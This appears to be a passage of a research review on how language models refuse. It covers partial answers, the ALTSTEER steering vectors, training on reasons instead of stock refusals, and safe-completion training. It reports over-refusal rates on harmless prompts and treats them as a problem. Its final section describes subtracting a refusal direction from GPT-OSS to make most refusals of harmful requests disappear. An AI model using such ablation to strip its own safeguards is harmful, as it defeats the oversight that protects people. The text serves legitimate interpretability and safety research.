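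Partial answers seem to be more common when a request has both legitimate and harmful uses. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research prompts, found nine models that refused fewer than half of these dual-use prompts and partially assisted with at least 10% of them. The partial answers ranged from a full synthesis protocol with a disclaimer, which is very dangerous, to a redirection toward harmless information, which provides almost none of the requested content.

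Li and colleagues also distinguish between offering an alternative and carrying it out. A model that says "I could write a training handout instead" has only offered one. Their judge model agreed with human labels on 99% of refusals when deciding whether the refusal was explicit, but on 83% when deciding whether the model had carried out an alternative, so counts of helpful refusals are less reliable than counts of refusals.

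Training may discourage partial answers. Zheng and colleagues had six reward models, which score answers and can guide training, rate all five strategies. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the ways of refusing, and the nine chat models in the study used it less than the others. The researchers didn't train any chat models with these reward models, so the link is only suggestive. Still, a shortage of partial answers may not reflect a limit on what models can represent.

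### Adding a second direction

Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, tried to make refusals more helpful by steering with two vectors at once. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and built the vectors as follows:

1. The refusal vector is the difference in means between harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered. Since both groups are harmful, the vector should reflect harmfulness less than the 2024 directions do.
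2. For the alternative vector, the researchers gave the model harmful prompts under two sets of instructions. One told it to refuse in a sentence, explain why the request was unsafe and suggest a safe alternative. The other told it to refuse in a sentence and add nothing. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases.
3. They then removed the part of the alternative vector that lies along the refusal vector:

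v′ = v_alt − (v_alt·v_ref / v_ref·v_ref) v_ref

In the toy example from section 1, the refusal vector is (3, 4). Suppose the alternative vector is (5, 0). The formula subtracts 15/25 × (3, 4) = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to (3, 4). Adding this to the harmful activation (5, 5) gives (8.2, 2.6), and the refusal projection is still 7.0. The new vector therefore changes the activation without changing the refusal signal at the layer where it is added, although later layers can mix the two (see section 5).

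The strengths of the two vectors change as the model writes. For Llama, at token i of at most 512, they are

refusal strength = 1.5 × (1 − √(i/512)), alternative strength = 1.0 × (1 + √(i/512))

| Token | Refusal strength | Alternative strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 128 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 0 | 2.0 |

The push toward refusal is therefore strongest at the start and then fades, while the push toward an alternative doubles. The system steers only when the prompt's final activation points toward refusal on average across the layers, so it mostly affects requests that the model was already likely to refuse.

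On the harmful prompts in AdvBench, the share of Llama's answers that both refused and gave an alternative rose from 12.9% to 79.0%. The share that refused at all barely changed, from 93.5% to 92.3%. Kwon and colleagues also tried each vector alone. The next table covers four sets of harmful prompts. Its last column is the product of the previous two and shows unsafe alternatives as a share of all answers.

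| Steering | Answers with a safe alternative | Answers with any alternative | Unsafe share of alternatives | Unsafe alternatives among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 24.5% | 8.6% | 2.1% |
| Refusal vector only | 23.0% | 24.4% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Alternative vector only | 50.0% | 66.6% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| Both | 61.1% | 74.6% | 18.0% | 13.4% |

Strengthening the refusal signal barely changed the number of alternatives offered. The alternative vector alone nearly tripled that number, even though it had no component along the refusal direction. A refusing model's response therefore depends on more than the refusal signal, which counts against premise 4.

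The two controls are not fully independent. With the refusal strength at 0.5, raising the alternative strength from 0.5 to 1.0 increased answers with alternatives from 27.6% to 72.1%, but reduced refusals from 84.6% to 78.1%. Using both vectors also increased the share of answers with an alternative that contained harmful information, from one in fifty to about one in seven.

Without steering, Qwen already refused and gave an alternative on 96.0% of AdvBench prompts, and steering raised this only to 97.7%. *HARC* obtained harmful answers from the same model by ablating its refusal direction, so a model can have a refusal direction and still give more informative refusals.

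### The refusal signal as the answer continues

Kwon and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between Llama's activations and the refusal vector as the model answered 200 harmful prompts. The similarity began at around 0.08 to 0.10, during openings such as "I can't provide". It crossed zero at about the 25th token and settled near −0.05 as the answers turned to what the model could offer.

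The researchers steered only at layer 13 and took each reading there before adding that token's steering. Earlier steering could therefore affect the reading only through the words the model had already written, so an unsteered Llama given the same text should show the same drop. This is some support for condition (b) in section 7, a refusal signal that can rise and fall during the answer.

This evidence is only partial support, because each prompt asked for one harmful thing, so there was no second harmful item to raise the signal again. The refusal vector also came from the end of the prompt, and *HARC* found that prompt-side and answer-side refusal directions can differ a lot. Some of the drop may reflect the difference between refusal phrases and ordinary prose.

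The order of the two pushes seems to matter less than would be expected from the method's design. On two prompt sets, the normal schedule produced refusals with alternatives 96% and 80% of the time. The reverse schedule, in which the push toward refusal grew and the push toward an alternative faded, still produced them 79% and 72% of the time. An abrupt switch from one vector to the other after the first sentence produced them only 11% and 12% of the time. Perhaps the model had by then finished a one-sentence refusal and was likely to end its response, but the researchers didn't test this.

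### An alternative is not part of the request

The judge model counted an answer as having an alternative if it gave a safe substitute, a support resource, educational context or an explanation of why the request was harmful. An answer like "I can't write that email, because phishing causes people to lose their savings" could therefore qualify, so the 79.0% on AdvBench is not a rate of component-level refusal.

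The prompts also contained no legitimate part for the model to fulfill. If a user asked only for the phishing email, a steered model might offer a guide to recognizing phishing, which happens to resemble the handout in the three-part message. If the user had asked for a phishing email and a birthday poem, the model could offer the same guide in place of the email and still not write the poem.

To write the poem, the model would have to track what the user requested and which items were acceptable. The alternative vector contains neither piece of information, because it gives the same general push toward being constructive on every prompt. The model's other activations would have to supply both, as they supplied the topic when Gemma refused to discuss yoga in section 2.

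The model could also produce these answers without steering. Kwon and colleagues built the alternative vector from cases in which they told the model to refuse, explain and suggest something safe. They acknowledge that having a model rewrite its bare refusals may give better answers than steering, though it requires generating the text again. Llama's usual short refusals therefore look more like a default than a limit on what it can do.

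### Training on reasons instead of stock phrases

That default may come partly from the examples developers use for safety training. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split typical refusals into a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason that follows. They then took models with no prior chat training and trained them on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety responses.

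The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with requests after each kind of training. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, so a lower rate is better. A higher rate is better for the harmless requests in XSTest and OKTest, which resemble harmful ones.

| Safety responses in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | *XSTest*, harmless | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
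| Stock refusal, then reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Dropping the stock refusal from the training responses greatly reduced over-refusal but slightly increased compliance on one of the harmful sets. The pattern was the same for Mistral 7B. Moving the stock refusal from the start of the training response to the end, instead of dropping it, raised Llama's compliance on harmless *XSTest* prompts from 39% to 60%.

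The wording of the refusal is only part of the problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason instead of a refusal, compliance on harmless *XSTest* prompts was 44%, compared with 71% for reasons alone. They suggest that any fixed opening encourages a model to respond to surface features of the request.

Another experiment tested this by adding the stock refusal only to training responses about one alarming word. When that word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%, but stayed at 88% to 90% when the refusal was added for other words instead. The effect was much less specific to the chosen word for "money". Compliance fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but also to 42% when any of the other words was, a difference of three of the 50 test prompts for each word.

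A request for a handout on phishing contains alarming words, so a model that has learned to associate those words with a stock refusal might reject it even if the user doesn't also ask for a fraudulent email. Training on reasons could prevent this. But the tests don't show whether the model would then help with the harmless part of a mixed request and refuse the rest, because none of the test prompts were mixed and the judge counted partial refusals of harmless prompts as failures.

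The effect also appeared without training, when Kim and Kim put two example safety responses in the original Llama model's prompt. The model complied with 52% of harmless *XSTest* prompts when the examples gave a stock refusal with reasons, and with 81% when they gave only reasons, so over-refusal is sensitive to the format of the responses a model has been shown. Kim and Kim did not measure refusal directions, so it is unclear whether these changes altered the refusal signal or only which requests triggered it.

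### Rewarding answers that are safe and helpful

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI developed safe-completion training, in which the reward depends on the safety of the answer instead of on whether the prompt is classed as one to answer or refuse. The method first shows the model examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, high-level guidance that leaves out dangerous detail, and, for requests that the model can't safely fulfill "even in part", a refusal with constructive alternatives.

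Reinforcement learning then scores the model's own answers. Each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

With some made-up scores, the possible answers to the phishing message would compare like this:

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Vague remarks on all three parts | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
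| Explanation and handout, declines the email | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Writes everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The component-level answer wins, because it gives the most help without losing safety.

OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. It tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers per prompt. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe as the refusal-trained model on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers scored slightly higher for helpfulness on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than one point higher on a four-point scale on malicious prompts.

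Human reviewers compared the two models on prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers and 87% of the other model's answers as safe. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with the rest tied.

GPT-5 showed larger gains over the older, refusal-trained o3. It was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less serious. On biology prompts, 14.7% of its unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 is also more capable and had different training data, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the training method.

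The helpfulness scale makes it difficult to tell what kind of help increased. A flat refusal scores 1, and general safety advice scores 2. An answer scores 3 if it partially addresses the request or provides a concrete alternative. The one-point gain on malicious prompts could therefore come from replacing flat refusals with safety advice, without fulfilling any part of a request. A score of 3 also combines partial answers and concrete alternatives, which Howard's labels separate.

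GPT-5's answer to the pyrotechnics question in section 1, which o3 had answered in full, combines refusal with help. It declines to give currents, resistances or a misfire probability, but refers the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offers to draft a checklist or a circuit template without numbers. The answer is useful, and it withholds some details while discussing others. But it mostly substitutes safer material for what the user wanted, and it offers the checklist and template without providing either.

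### What partial answers reveal about the refusal signal

Safe-completion training shows that models can learn to give answers between flat refusal and full compliance. OpenAI measured the models' answers, not their activations, so the results don't show whether the refusal signal is still one-dimensional. The training might have left a single refusal direction in place, added others, or taught the models to leave out dangerous content without using the refusal direction.

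If a model with one refusal direction wrote the handout and declined the email, the conclusion of the four-premise inference would be false for that model. But that result alone wouldn't show whether premise 3 or premise 4 was false, so some uncertainty about the mechanism would remain.

ALTSTEER is more direct evidence against premise 4, because the researchers changed the content of refusals by intervening along a different direction. But they changed whether the refusal came with an alternative, not which parts of the request the model answered. So premise 4 is doubtful as a general claim, but nobody has yet refuted it with a mixed request.

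### Refusal directions in GPT-OSS

Measuring refusal directions in a model that had safe-completion training would best connect the two kinds of evidence. The closest candidate here is OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* examined along with two others. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token (4 of 32 in GPT-OSS 20B).

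The researchers computed a difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts, as in the 2024 study, and subtracted it while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. The table shows the share of these attacks that counted as successful.

| Safety instructions in the prompt | No steering | Refusal direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 94% |
| Short instruction to refuse | 0% | 66% |
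| Longer safety guidelines | 0% | 83% |

A single direction can therefore suppress most refusals in GPT-OSS, although safety instructions weaken the effect. The researchers didn't test whether adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so their results address only half of the 2024 evidence.

The researchers also tried to find where the signal comes from. Steering with a direction taken from one expert's output recovered an average of 78% of the full effect across the three models when the researchers could choose the expert from any layer, and 54% when the expert had to be in the same place as the full direction. For GPT-OSS with the longer safety guidelines, the figures were 34% and 16%. The researchers conclude that refusal is spread unevenly through these models and doesn't come from a single mechanism.

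That conclusion is compatible with one refusal direction, because many components can contribute to the same direction, as they do in OLMo. Removing all their contributions at once can therefore have a much larger effect than removing any one.

However, the study is weak evidence about safe-completion training. It assumes that GPT-OSS shares key alignment properties with OpenAI's leading models, but doesn't establish that GPT-OSS had this training. The prompt template also starts the model at its final answer, skipping the written reasoning where a model with this training would normally work out what it can safely provide. Finally, the judge could label an answer only as a refusal, a full response or a non-response, so there was no category for partial answers.

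OpenAI's controlled pair would allow a much better test, since those models differ only in their safety training. Researchers could compute a refusal direction in each model, give both models mixed requests, and score each part of the response separately. If the safe-completion model wrote the handout and declined the email, and ablating one direction made it write the email too, that would show that a model can refuse only part of a request even when a single direction controls its refusal.
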